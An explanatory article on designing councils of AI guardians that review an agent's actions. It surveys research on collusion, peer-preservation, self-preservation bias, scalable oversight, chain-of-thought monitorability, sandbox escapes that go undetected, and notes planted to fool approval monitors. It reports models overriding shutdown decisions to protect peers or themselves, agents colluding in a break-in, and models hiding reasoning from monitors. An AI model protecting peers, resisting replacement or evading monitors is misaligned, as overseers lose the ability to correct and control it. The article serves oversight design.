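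An outside group repeated the experiment on five of the models, with 50 runs per condition. *Peer preservation in LLMs: a replication and deep dive* confirms the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues told the group that they had rerun Gemini 3 Flash with an unchanged setup and had also failed to reproduce their published figures. Google may have changed the model without changing its name. More reasoning increased the behavior in Gemini 3 Flash and decreased it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. A company would therefore have to test a guardian in the settings it plans to use, and again after updates, rather than rely on published rates.

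When the group replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, the four models tested protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI. This suggests a more general cause than loyalty among AIs, such as reluctance to harm a colleague. The bias would still distort a council's votes if the guardians knew that a block could get the agent retired.

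Not every model is protective. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Rundong Yang gave shutdown decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Some overrode the decision, some refused on principle, and some fully complied. Like Potter and colleagues, Yang found that models protected themselves more when a partner was present, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 1 to 43 percent.

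A guardian built on the same model as the agent might have another reason to be lenient, because retiring that model would retire the guardian too. Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models to judge software upgrades, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed successor. Most of the models trained to follow instructions based their judgment on their role rather than the upgrade's merits more than 60 percent of the time.

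Newer models still treat some AIs better than others. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how often five models comforted, helped or protected another AI in seven work settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for members of their own family, while Grok 4.3 did less for another Grok. Averaged across settings, the differences were at most 13 points. But comforting an agent after a hostile code review is very different from approving its dangerous commands, and the researchers note that nobody has established a link between this kind of regard and collusion in current models.

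### When collusion is easy and when it is hard

Researchers have argued about collusion more than they have measured it. Eric Drexler bases his argument that builders can prevent it on a list of conditions, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints from an earlier technical report. He wrote the list for very capable systems that answer questions, but it applies just as well to guardians.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
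|---|---|
| Few parties have to take part | Many parties have to take part |
| It works even if some parties defect | One defector can spoil it |
| The parties have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any party can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others did | Each decision stands alone and is hard to observe |
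| They all know that these conditions hold | They don't know their strategic situation |

Opposed goals have much the same effect as rewarding a defector, which has no separate entry in the list. They let an auditor gain by exposing a bad plan. Paul Christiano's scheme does this by giving a successful challenger some of the proposer's points.

Drexler argues that the conditions in the right-hand column are practical and that developers often have other reasons to want them. A company that wants good answers will ask several different systems and have others criticize the results. It will also tend to use fixed models that don't remember earlier cases, because their results are more stable.

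Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected when Drexler posted the argument online in 2022. He thought that if twenty systems far more intelligent than people would all do better by cooperating than by all defecting, it would take a certain hubris to expect that people could make them defect. The systems might not need to exchange messages, since each could predict the others' reasoning and then cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. He also thought that having AIs spy on one another was dangerous in itself, because it requires them to think about other minds and about deception.

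Drexler replied that he had claimed only that some arrangements of capable systems won't collude, and that examples of arrangements that would collude don't refute this. He also rejected the picture of twenty minds with plans of their own, since a system can be extremely good at prediction or design without pursuing any goal in the world. Yudkowsky conceded that some sets of superintelligent systems would betray one another, but doubted that developers could reliably produce them with current training methods. He added that weaker systems might well fail to cooperate, but would be of little use unless they could protect the world from the stronger systems that came next. Drexler thought the weaker systems could do this by helping people plan, test and build defenses in advance.

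Another critic in the same discussion raised a more practical objection, that copies of one model may have no reason to defect against one another and nobody knows how to give them one. Drexler accepted that collusion between copies needs careful attention, and said that builders must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. The critic also pointed out that someone choosing between safety methods needs to know how likely each is to work, not just that a safe arrangement exists.

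Much of the dispute depends on whether the systems share goals. Yudkowsky assumes that all twenty gain by cooperating, but a guardian with no stake in the old exports gains nothing by helping the agent delete them. If training gives capable models goals that they share with one another and not with people, limits on communication may only delay collusion. If it doesn't, the models may have little reason to collude. Neither side offered experiments that would settle this.

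In the closest real case, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had set up their own message board. According to Cassel and colleagues, the evaluator METR found that some joined the attack out of "a general inclination to help their peers", and that some sacrificed their own task scores to test techniques for the others. The agents came from one developer and could talk freely, so at least two of Drexler's conditions favored cooperation. But they were fellow workers, not guardians, and the incident doesn't show how a guardian from another company, with no access to the message board, would have voted.

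### A council of three

The council on the full server has only three members, and the voting rule determines whether one honest guardian can block an action. If one objection is enough to block it, the agent needs all three guardians on its side. Under majority rule it needs two, and if all three must object to block an action, it needs only one.

Suppose each guardian has a 10 percent chance of being willing to collude with the agent, independently of the others. This figure is invented to illustrate how much the rule matters.

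| Voting rule | Agent has enough partners, three guardians | Agent has enough partners, five guardians |
|---|---|---|
| One objection blocks | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| A majority must object | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| All must object | 27% | 41% |

Adding guardians therefore makes collusion harder under the first two rules and easier under the last. This helps explain another disagreement in the 2022 discussion. One participant said that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather a critical mass of supporters in a large one. Drexler answered that large conspiracies are more likely to contain a defector. The participant's argument fits a council in which a few members are enough to approve an action, while Drexler's fits one in which any single member can veto it.

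Copies of one model would probably all collude or all refuse, so the chance is about 10 percent under every rule. Guardians from three developers would be less likely to all make the same choice.

The guardians on the server don't need to communicate with one another, so the company can easily close the channels between them. It can't close the channel from the agent, because the guardians have to read the command they are judging. Even if the company wipes the guardians' memories between cases, the agent may still have a record of which of its earlier commands they approved. The guardians may also have learned more about their situation than the company has told them, since their training data could include public descriptions of similar systems.

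These precautions work only against guardians that need to coordinate, and a biased or protective guardian can act alone. If all three guardians know that a fifth block will retire the agent, each might vote to spare it without communicating with the others.

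## When guardians are less capable than the AI they judge

A guardian with no reason to favor the agent can still approve a dangerous action because it doesn't understand what the action will do. Suppose that, instead of one-line deletions, the agent on the full server submits a 300-line script that compresses, moves and deletes files in 40 folders. A less capable guardian might read every line and still not realize that the script will make the payroll program fail in December.

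Companies have good reasons to use a weaker model as the guardian. The agent has to wait for each review, and the company has to pay for each guardian's work. A smaller model, or one that reasons less before answering, is faster and cheaper. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognizing risk and working out what the user wanted, but the version of Auto-review they described in April 2026 ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning.

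A company may also trust an older model more, because people have had longer to find its faults and a model that is worse at planning is presumably worse at hiding a plan. The company will probably upgrade the agent whenever a better model comes out, so the gap between agent and guardian can widen without anyone intending it.

### When judging is easier than doing

A weaker guardian may be good enough if judging an action takes less skill than choosing it. This is often true of computer code, where writing a correct change can require a long search but a single demonstrable fault is enough to reject it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, 2025) limited how much OpenAI's code reviewer could reason and counted how many known bugs it still found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the reasoning used to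 write the code. More reasoning mostly reduced false alarms.

Less reassuringly, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human code as its budget shrank. An earlier AI reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't count any that both had missed. The reviewer and the author were also the same underlying model, so although checking took less effort than writing, a less capable model might not have managed it. The reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the whole codebase and run code.

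Research proposals are much harder to judge. Nobody can run a proposal to see whether it works, and finding out may take months. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers scored confidently and at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with them about which proposal is better 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. The results of almost all the models could not be distinguished from guessing, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best agents.

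With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the results are weak evidence of which model judges best. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little reasoning and no web search.

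Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 were not good judges, even though they are newer and more capable than the model that wrote the proposals. Checking whether any program on the server reads a folder is more like checking code. A guardian's approval of a plan to reorganize the company's backups would mean less, because deciding whether such a plan is wise is more like judging research.

### Measuring the gap

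Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They had models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop misbehavior and a "Houdini" tries to get away with it. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each model has one rating as a Guard, G, and another as a Houdini, H, and the ratings predict the result of a game:

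Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The chance is 50 percent if the ratings are equal, 24 percent if the Houdini is 200 points ahead, and 9 percent if it is 400 points ahead.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model played as well as possible. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern.

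The slope of the line relating general ability to skill in a role matters because the same gain in general ability can improve the two roles by different amounts. Suppose a guardian and an agent start evenly matched, and every 100 points of general ability add 30 points to a model's rating as a Guard but 80 to its rating as a Houdini. If a company upgrades both by 400 points of general ability, the guardian's chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 percent, even though the gap in general ability between them hasn't changed.

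| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Secretly eliminate the other players | Work out who is doing it and vote them out | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned answer | Choose between two opposing answers | Guards improve, Houdinis don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program | Decide whether the program is suspicious | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
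| Wargames | Play an AI trying to escape from a company | Play the monitor trying to stop it | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4% |

On Chatbot Arena, a gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91 percent of the time. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, except in Debate, where they level off at about 50 percent, the rate a judge would get by tossing a coin.

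The percentages in the table are for nested oversight with the best number of steps. In nested oversight, as Engels and colleagues call it, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks one that is stronger still. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both ratings rise one point for every point of general ability. Against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, the Guard wins 50 percent of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. Without the 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent. A council reviews the agent directly, in one step, so in these games it would do no better than the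 percentages in the table.

The figure for Backdoor Code seems to conflict with the finding that even the strongest Houdinis barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest Guards. The figure presumably depends on extending the fitted lines to stronger models than the ones tested. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked as intended, not because they hid their faults better.

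All the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and playing an escaping AI in a game is much easier than actually escaping. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are weak evidence about current guardians. The difference between the games is more useful. In Debate and Wargames, a stronger Guard won more often, but a stronger Houdini hardly did. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight like these, where greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

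### Agents that are harder to monitor

A weaker guardian can get help from the agent's *chain of thought*, the text that a model writes while working out what to do. A plan in plain words is easier to judge than the commands that carry it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that reading this text could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

That help is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in May 2026 that this could happen. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented evidence that it was. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than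 we anticipated".

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told.

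In another AISI test, which is closer to a guardian's job, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32 percent, so the trend isn't perfectly steady. The Mythos 5.2 tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

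*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding, from its own tests, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did of theirs.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines what affects models' ability to reason without writing anything down and to control their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training, before any fine-tuning, were also better at unwritten reasoning. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text from other models could both improve control over written reasoning. This complicates OpenAI's finding, reported in March, that models had surprisingly little of that control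 and that further training reduced it.

Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although they call both of their measures imperfect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better tend to do more reasoning without writing it down. If this is right, developers can't easily avoid the problem, because better prediction is much of what makes a new model more capable.

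Developers may be able to offset some of this difficulty with further training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that is informative about its output. Earlier training had made three models' reasoning harder to monitor, and the extra stage improved monitoring in all three. But a model trained this way may still do part of its reasoning without writing it down.

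Auto mode's guardian sees none of the agent's explanations, and Auto-review's doesn't see its hidden reasoning, so neither loses anything directly. But showing a weaker guardian the agent's reasoning will probably help it less with each new agent. The same trend is a reason to keep an older model as the guardian, since it has to write down more of its reasoning and people can more easily check how it reached a verdict.

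### Adding more weak guardians

Voting corrects mistakes that guardians make on different cases, but it can't supply an ability that none of them has. Some dangerous actions may be too complicated for any of the guardians to understand, and upgrading the agent they judge can make such actions more common. If these grow to 30 percent of dangerous actions, a council will miss at least 30 percent whether it has three members or thirty. A single guardian that could understand every action but missed 17 percent of the dangerous ones through ordinary mistakes would do better than either council.

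The guardians could instead object to anything they don't understand. They would then stop approving harmful actions that confuse them, but they would also object to harmless actions that are too complicated for them. If they don't understand 5 percent of harmless actions, 10,000 actions would lead to about 500 needless blocks or escalations. The guardians would also have to recognize when they haven't understood something, which is a separate skill.

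Some failures that look like a lack of ability can be fixed with better instructions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors on cases in which the warning sign was a value of the wrong kind for the field requested. All nine performed near chance, on average 39 percentage points below what a monitor could have achieved with the same information. More capable models did not clearly do better, though with nine models the study could have detected only a large effect. A program of about 20 lines could make the comparison perfectly, and adding one sentence that told the models what to compare raised their accuracy to at least 99.7 percent. A company should therefore try better instructions before paying for more guardians or a bigger one.

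Weak models can also contribute by criticizing. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a strong model improved its results by revising its answers in response to a weaker model's criticism. The researchers consider criticizing more manageable for a weak model than judging. Auto mode does something similar when it tells the agent why it blocked an action. This helps if the agent is trying to do what the user wants, but an agent with a harmful goal of its own has no reason to use the criticism as the guardian intended.

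### An able guardian or a different one

OpenAI's evidence favors using the strongest guardian available. According to AISI, developers already typically use one frontier AI to monitor another. But the strongest guardian will often be the agent's own model or a closely related one, which is more likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Even models from different developers seem to make more similar errors as they improve.

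Similarity to the agent matters because of how honest mistakes reach the guardian. The agent proposes a dangerous deletion when it has failed to notice the danger. The guardian's overall miss rate is therefore less important than its miss rate on the cases that the agent gets wrong. If the agent fails to recognize a share a of dangerous actions, the guardian misses a share m, and their errors have a correlation of r, dividing the formula for the joint miss rate by a gives:

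misses among the agent's mistakes = m + r√(m(1 − m)(1 − a)/a)

The next table uses invented miss rates and assumes that the agent fails to recognize 10 percent of dangerous actions. The correlations come from studies of other tasks, by Scarinci and colleagues for a single model and by Gorbett and colleagues within and between model families.

| Guardian | Misses overall | Correlation with the agent | Misses among the agent's mistakes |
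|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the agent | 10% | 0.53 | 58% |
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 42% |
| Another family, equally able | 10% | 0.26 | 33% |
| Another family, weaker | 17% | 0.26 | 46% |
| Another family, much weaker | 25% | 0.26 | 59% |

The company's best choice is an equally able guardian from another model family, if it can get one. Otherwise, a weaker guardian from another family is better than a copy of the agent as long as it misses less than about 24 percent of dangerous actions overall. To be better than a guardian from the agent's own family, it has to miss less than about 15 percent, so coming from a different family makes up for only a modest loss of ability. Neither ability nor a different family helps when the guardian lacks the facts. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a more capable guardian in Codex did no better than the usual one when nobody had stated the rules.

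The formula doesn't apply to an agent that knows its action is harmful. To stop that agent, a guardian has to recognize what the agent is concealing and be willing to object. A copy of the agent may be better at recognizing the concealment but may also share the agent's goals. An older model from another developer is less likely to share those goals but is easier to mislead. No one seems to have measured how much ability a company should give up for a guardian that is less likely to share the agent's goals.

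A council can include both kinds of guardian and give each a veto. But weaker models are also worse at working out what the user wanted, so the weaker guardian's veto will probably cause more false blocks. The company could limit that veto to the kinds of action the weaker guardian has judged well in tests, such as simple deletions, and leave the 300-line scripts to the more capable one.

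## Ways to make guardians independent

A company that adds another developer's model to its council varies only the model family. It could also give the guardians different training data, instructions, records to read, rewards, operators and owners. These changes address different failures, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Model family, training data and instructions

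Mixing model families should reduce favoritism and shared mistakes. The case that it reduces favoritism is fairly good, because the own-family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured shouldn't lead a guardian to favor an agent from another family.

The evidence on shared mistakes is more disappointing. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 models from nine families look for backdoors in short programs. The score measured how well a model ranked backdoored programs above honest ones while wrongly flagging at most 10 percent of the honest ones. Guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Jha then paired monitors with equally skilled partners from the same family or a different one. Pairs from different families scored 0.008 lower on average than pairs from the same family, a difference well within chance.

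The monitors' individual skill mattered far more than their independence. Individual scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.80, and no method of choosing a panel by the correlations between its members beat the best single monitor on new cases. But Jha's panels averaged their members' scores, and averaging can hide a warning from one monitor that would block the decision if each monitor had a veto.

The study also shows why a low correlation between monitors can be a bad sign. Good monitors agree because they find the same real backdoors, while poor ones disagree because each makes its own mistakes. A company that picks guardians for their low correlation may therefore be picking bad ones. The results also depended on which models were in the pool. With 22 monitors, those from the same family agreed significantly more than those from different families, but the difference was no longer significant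 when Jha added two more.

Separate training data should also reduce shared mistakes, but models from different companies can still share training data. Jha counted any model trained on Qwen's output as a Qwen model, whoever released it. There seems to be no experiment that varies only the guardians' original training data, probably because training large models from scratch for an experiment would cost too much.

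Guardians can be made to differ more cheaply by fine-tuning one model or varying its instructions. Koran and colleagues, whose work Jha extended, used both methods to make twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini. About 95 percent of the varied groups of five beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at roughly the same cost. The best varied group of three gained 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors. Varying one model can therefore help, but the monitors still share any mistakes that come from the underlying model. Kohli reworded the instructions for a whole panel at once, which made little difference.

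### What each guardian reads

Giving guardians different records to check has the best evidence behind it, but few designs do it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this on payments. An agent proposes to pay a supplier, and each guardian checks the account number, amount and other details against one of three records: the invoice email, the company's accounting system, or the supplier's web portal. There are twelve guardians, one for each combination of four small models and three records. All twelve also read the agent's note justifying the payment.

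When an attacker tampered with one record, only the guardians reading that record approved the fraud. This result was partly built into the experiment, since no other guardian saw the tampering. The more informative result is that the shared note rarely got frauds approved. Even the most successful notes persuaded their target in only 8.3 percent of the cases used to develop them.

Getting correct payments blocked was much easier. Zanolini wrote 38 notes to do this, each aimed at one or two model families. All 38 worked on guardians running on Ministral, whichever family they were meant for, and nine worked on those running on Llama. The results depended on how well each model resisted planted instructions. Under attack, guardians that read the same record tended to fail together (a rank correlation of 0.70), while belonging to the same model family predicted almost nothing about whether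 they would (0.01).

Zanolini therefore proposes counting records instead of votes. A payment goes ahead only if guardians reading at least two different records approve it. In a test where nearly every payment came with an attack, this rule blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4 percent, and a simple majority blocked 57 percent. The first two rules each let through about 0.1 percent of frauds.

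One attack defeated the two-record rule by getting ten of the twelve guardians to block correct payments. The two that still approved both read the invoice. No voting rule could have fixed this, because a forged invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment.

The rule also works only if each record is enough to expose a false payment, which isn't true everywhere. On the full server, perhaps only the list of scheduled jobs mentions payroll. Guardians reading two other records would then approve the deletion, so the guardian that reads the job list needs a veto, like any other specialist.

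Records that look separate can also have a common origin. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes finding the smallest number of underlying faults that could reach enough guardians to approve an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and one faulty data feed supplies three of the guardians, that number is one. Adding guardians can't raise it while three approvals are still enough, because the same three can still approve. Discovering another shared cause can lower the number but not raise it.

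The count is reliable only if the list of causes behind it is complete. For example, three copies of one model reading three separate records look safe if the list covers only data, but unsafe if it also includes the model. He and Yu support their method with proofs and simulations, and have published a set of 120 tasks for testing it on real models.

### Rewards, operators and owners

Separate rewards are meant to prevent favoritism and collusion. A company selects for leniency if it keeps the guardians that cause the fewest delays, and for conformity if it trains guardians to agree with one another. It could instead score each guardian separately on cases with known answers. Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion rest on the same reasoning, but neither they nor this scoring method has been tested in an experiment on guardians.

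The operator is whoever runs the guardians and can change their settings. If a company rents models from three developers through one cloud account, the models have a single operator, and one stolen password could disable the whole council. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) separates the parts of a system that propose an action, decide on it, issue the permission and enforce it, so that only the deciding part can widen what an agent may do. No measurements support this design yet, and a company that runs every part can still change them all.

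Giving the guardians a different owner from the agent addresses capture, where the company that profits from the agent also controls its guardians. Such a company might quietly make the guardians less strict when they slow the product down. An outside owner has less reason to do so, but may still be lenient with a customer that can cancel the contract. The evidence for separate ownership is an analogy with auditors and licensing bodies, and nobody appears to have compared the error rates of guardians with different owners.

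### Members that are not language models

A council can include ordinary programs. To counter the attack that left only invoice readers approving, Zanolini added a thirteenth guardian, a program that compares a payment's details with the accounting system and is unaffected by notes. The approvals now came from two records, and the two-record rule worked against every attack that had reliably fooled the guardians. In a plain vote, the fooled models would have outvoted the program.

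A forged accounting record would still fool it. Zanolini calculates that if an attacker can forge one record and persuade every language model, a company needs three such programs, each reading its own independent record, so that two still give the right answer.

Fixed rules and language models also tend to miss different things. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a way to combine them in which the strictest verdict wins and silence counts as a reason to hold the action. A hackathon team used this combination on invoices, and the paper reports results from the team's own files. In a blind test with 600 invoices that should not have been paid, the model alone paid 337, the rules alone paid 174, and the combination paid 29. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have paid about 98. Counting silence as a hold may explain some of the difference,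 but the model and the rules probably also tended to miss different invoices. After the team added more checks, the combination paid none of 300 bad invoices in another test.

Formal checks give stronger guarantees, but about narrower questions. For example, a program might prove that a script can't change anything outside a given folder. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) suggests letting an agent run an approved calculation, such as one for a drug dosage, and submit a proof that the approved code produced the result, though this proof doesn't show that the dosage formula is right.

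None of these members can judge whether "clean up the old branches" gives permission to delete a colleague's branch. Zanolini notes that fixed rules can compare account numbers, but even finding the amount in an email takes some reading. A payment can match every record and still be a duplicate. Rules can't assess a contract clause or tell whether a message will mislead its recipient. Zanolini concedes that if every record were a neat table, three rule programs could handle the payment task without any AI. A company should probably use rules for whatever they can check and save its language models for the rest.

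### One release, confirmed from outside

Some facts are available only from systems outside the agent's reach. In the design that Salfeld-Nebgen published in June 2026, those systems sign the facts they can attest to. The agent can plan freely, but it has no credentials for high-risk actions, so it can't carry them out by itself.

Suppose the agent has finished a new feature and tells a central hub that it plans to release the feature to customers. The hub issues a random identifier for this one request and lists three confirmations the agent must collect.

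The agent goes to the testing system, which confirms that the tests passed and covered 94.2 percent of the code. The code-review system reports how many reviewers approved the change and how many of their comments remain unresolved. A security scanner reports any serious vulnerabilities. Each system uses its own secret key to sign its answer, the identifier and an expiry time.

The agent brings the answers back to the hub. It can't alter them without invalidating the signatures, and it can't reuse answers from an earlier release because the identifier would be wrong. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule. The tests must have passed with at least 80 percent coverage, at least two reviewers must have approved, and there must be no unresolved comments and no critical or high-severity vulnerabilities.

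If all these conditions hold, the hub either releases the feature or gives the agent a permission limited to that action. Otherwise it refuses, even if the only problem is that a source didn't respond. The hub records its decision and the evidence in a log that outsiders can recheck.

In the full-server example, the rule could require the payroll system to confirm that it needs nothing in the folder. That would save the December file, but only if someone had put payroll on the list of systems that must confirm. Separate keys also help with the problem of a single operator, because even the hub's operator can't forge another system's answer, though whoever writes the rule can still remove a required confirmation.

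A signature proves who supplied a fact but doesn't guarantee that the fact is true. Confirmations expire because a fact may also stop being true before the action runs. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could still reach a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the rules. There is a working prototype but no published error rates.

### Conferring before the vote

Guardians can vote without seeing one another's answers, or they can discuss the case first. When the guardians are language models, discussion often doesn't improve their decisions.

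In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions, then took a majority vote either on their first answers or after a debate. In the debates, each copy saw the others' answers and could revise its own.

| Questions | One copy correct | Vote after two rounds of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
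| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Average of all seven tests | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B. With a Llama model, the plain vote also averaged higher, at 72.4 percent against 69.9 percent for the best form of debate. Longer debates did worse. A larger Qwen model scored about the same with voting and debate on the two tests it was given. On the medical questions, debate did help when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, scoring 84.2 percent against 82.4 percent for a plain vote among the same roles.

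Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose a copy has ten points of belief, six of them on the right answer, so it gives that answer 60 percent of the time. It then sees five answers, including its own, and adds a point for each. If every copy is right 60 percent of the time, on average three of the new points go to the right answer and two go to wrong answers. The copy now has nine of its 15 points on the right answer, which is still 60 percent. A single debate can raise or lower this percentage, but on average it doesn't change.

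A majority vote is more accurate than the average copy, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. On a yes-or-no question, if five copies are each right about 60 percent of the time and answer independently, their majority would be right 68 percent of the time. Debate makes the answers more alike, so voting improves accuracy less.

The proof assumes that models only count one another's answers. It doesn't cover cases where one guardian tells two others about the payroll file and neither knew about it. That new information should change their votes.

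Models also give up correct answers when other models seem to disagree. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 models questions, then asked again after showing them answers supposedly from other models. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models replaced with the wrong answer they were shown.

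| Answers shown | General knowledge | Advanced science | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct answer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses. But even among answers that a model had kept when it saw one wrong answer, it dropped 14.7 percent on general knowledge and 34.4 percent on science when it saw four wrong answers.

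Other experiments found a similar pattern at very different rates. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), between 8 and 90 percent of agents gave in to the majority, depending on the model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that usually solved the tasks when working alone conformed only 10.4 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which is where a council most needs an independent opinion. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every leading model it tested, mainly toward answers close to the model's own. In that study, ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

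Telling guardians to stand firm can also make them reject valid corrections. On general knowledge questions, the strongest such instruction that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the share of correct answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of valid corrections they accepted from others by 15.3 points. Asking the models to work through the question first improved both figures on subjects such as mathematics, where they could check the answer, but didn't help with recall.

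For a council in which one objection blocks an action, the first votes should be secret. Suppose three guardians each miss 17 percent of dangerous actions independently. Exactly one of them objects to 7.2 percent of dangerous actions. If that guardian backed down 22.8 percent of the time, the council's miss rate would rise from 0.49 to about 2.1 percent. (The 22.8 percent comes from quiz questions and four opponents, so this is only an illustration.)

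Secret votes alone aren't enough when the guardians read different records. One guardian's records may show that the folder contains a file called rates.csv, and another's that payroll opens a file of that name every December. Neither guardian has a reason to object until they share these facts. A sensible compromise is to record the votes secretly, let any objection stand, and, if all the guardians approved, have them exchange facts and vote again. The second round can only add objections, so it can reduce misses but not increase them, though it will also cause some extra false blocks.

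Majority rule makes it harder to decide whether guardians should communicate, because a lone guardian that is right has to persuade at least one other. Under majority rule, guardians should share facts and their sources, but not their votes. Hussain and Nielbo found that giving a short reason persuaded models slightly more than a bare answer did, while expressing certainty persuaded them less.

### How to test a council

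To test its guardians together, a company can collect past incidents, near misses and harmless actions that look alarming, then mix them into the guardians' normal work without marking them as tests. A test deletion shouldn't delete anything, even if the council approves it. The company records each guardian's first vote, before any discussion.

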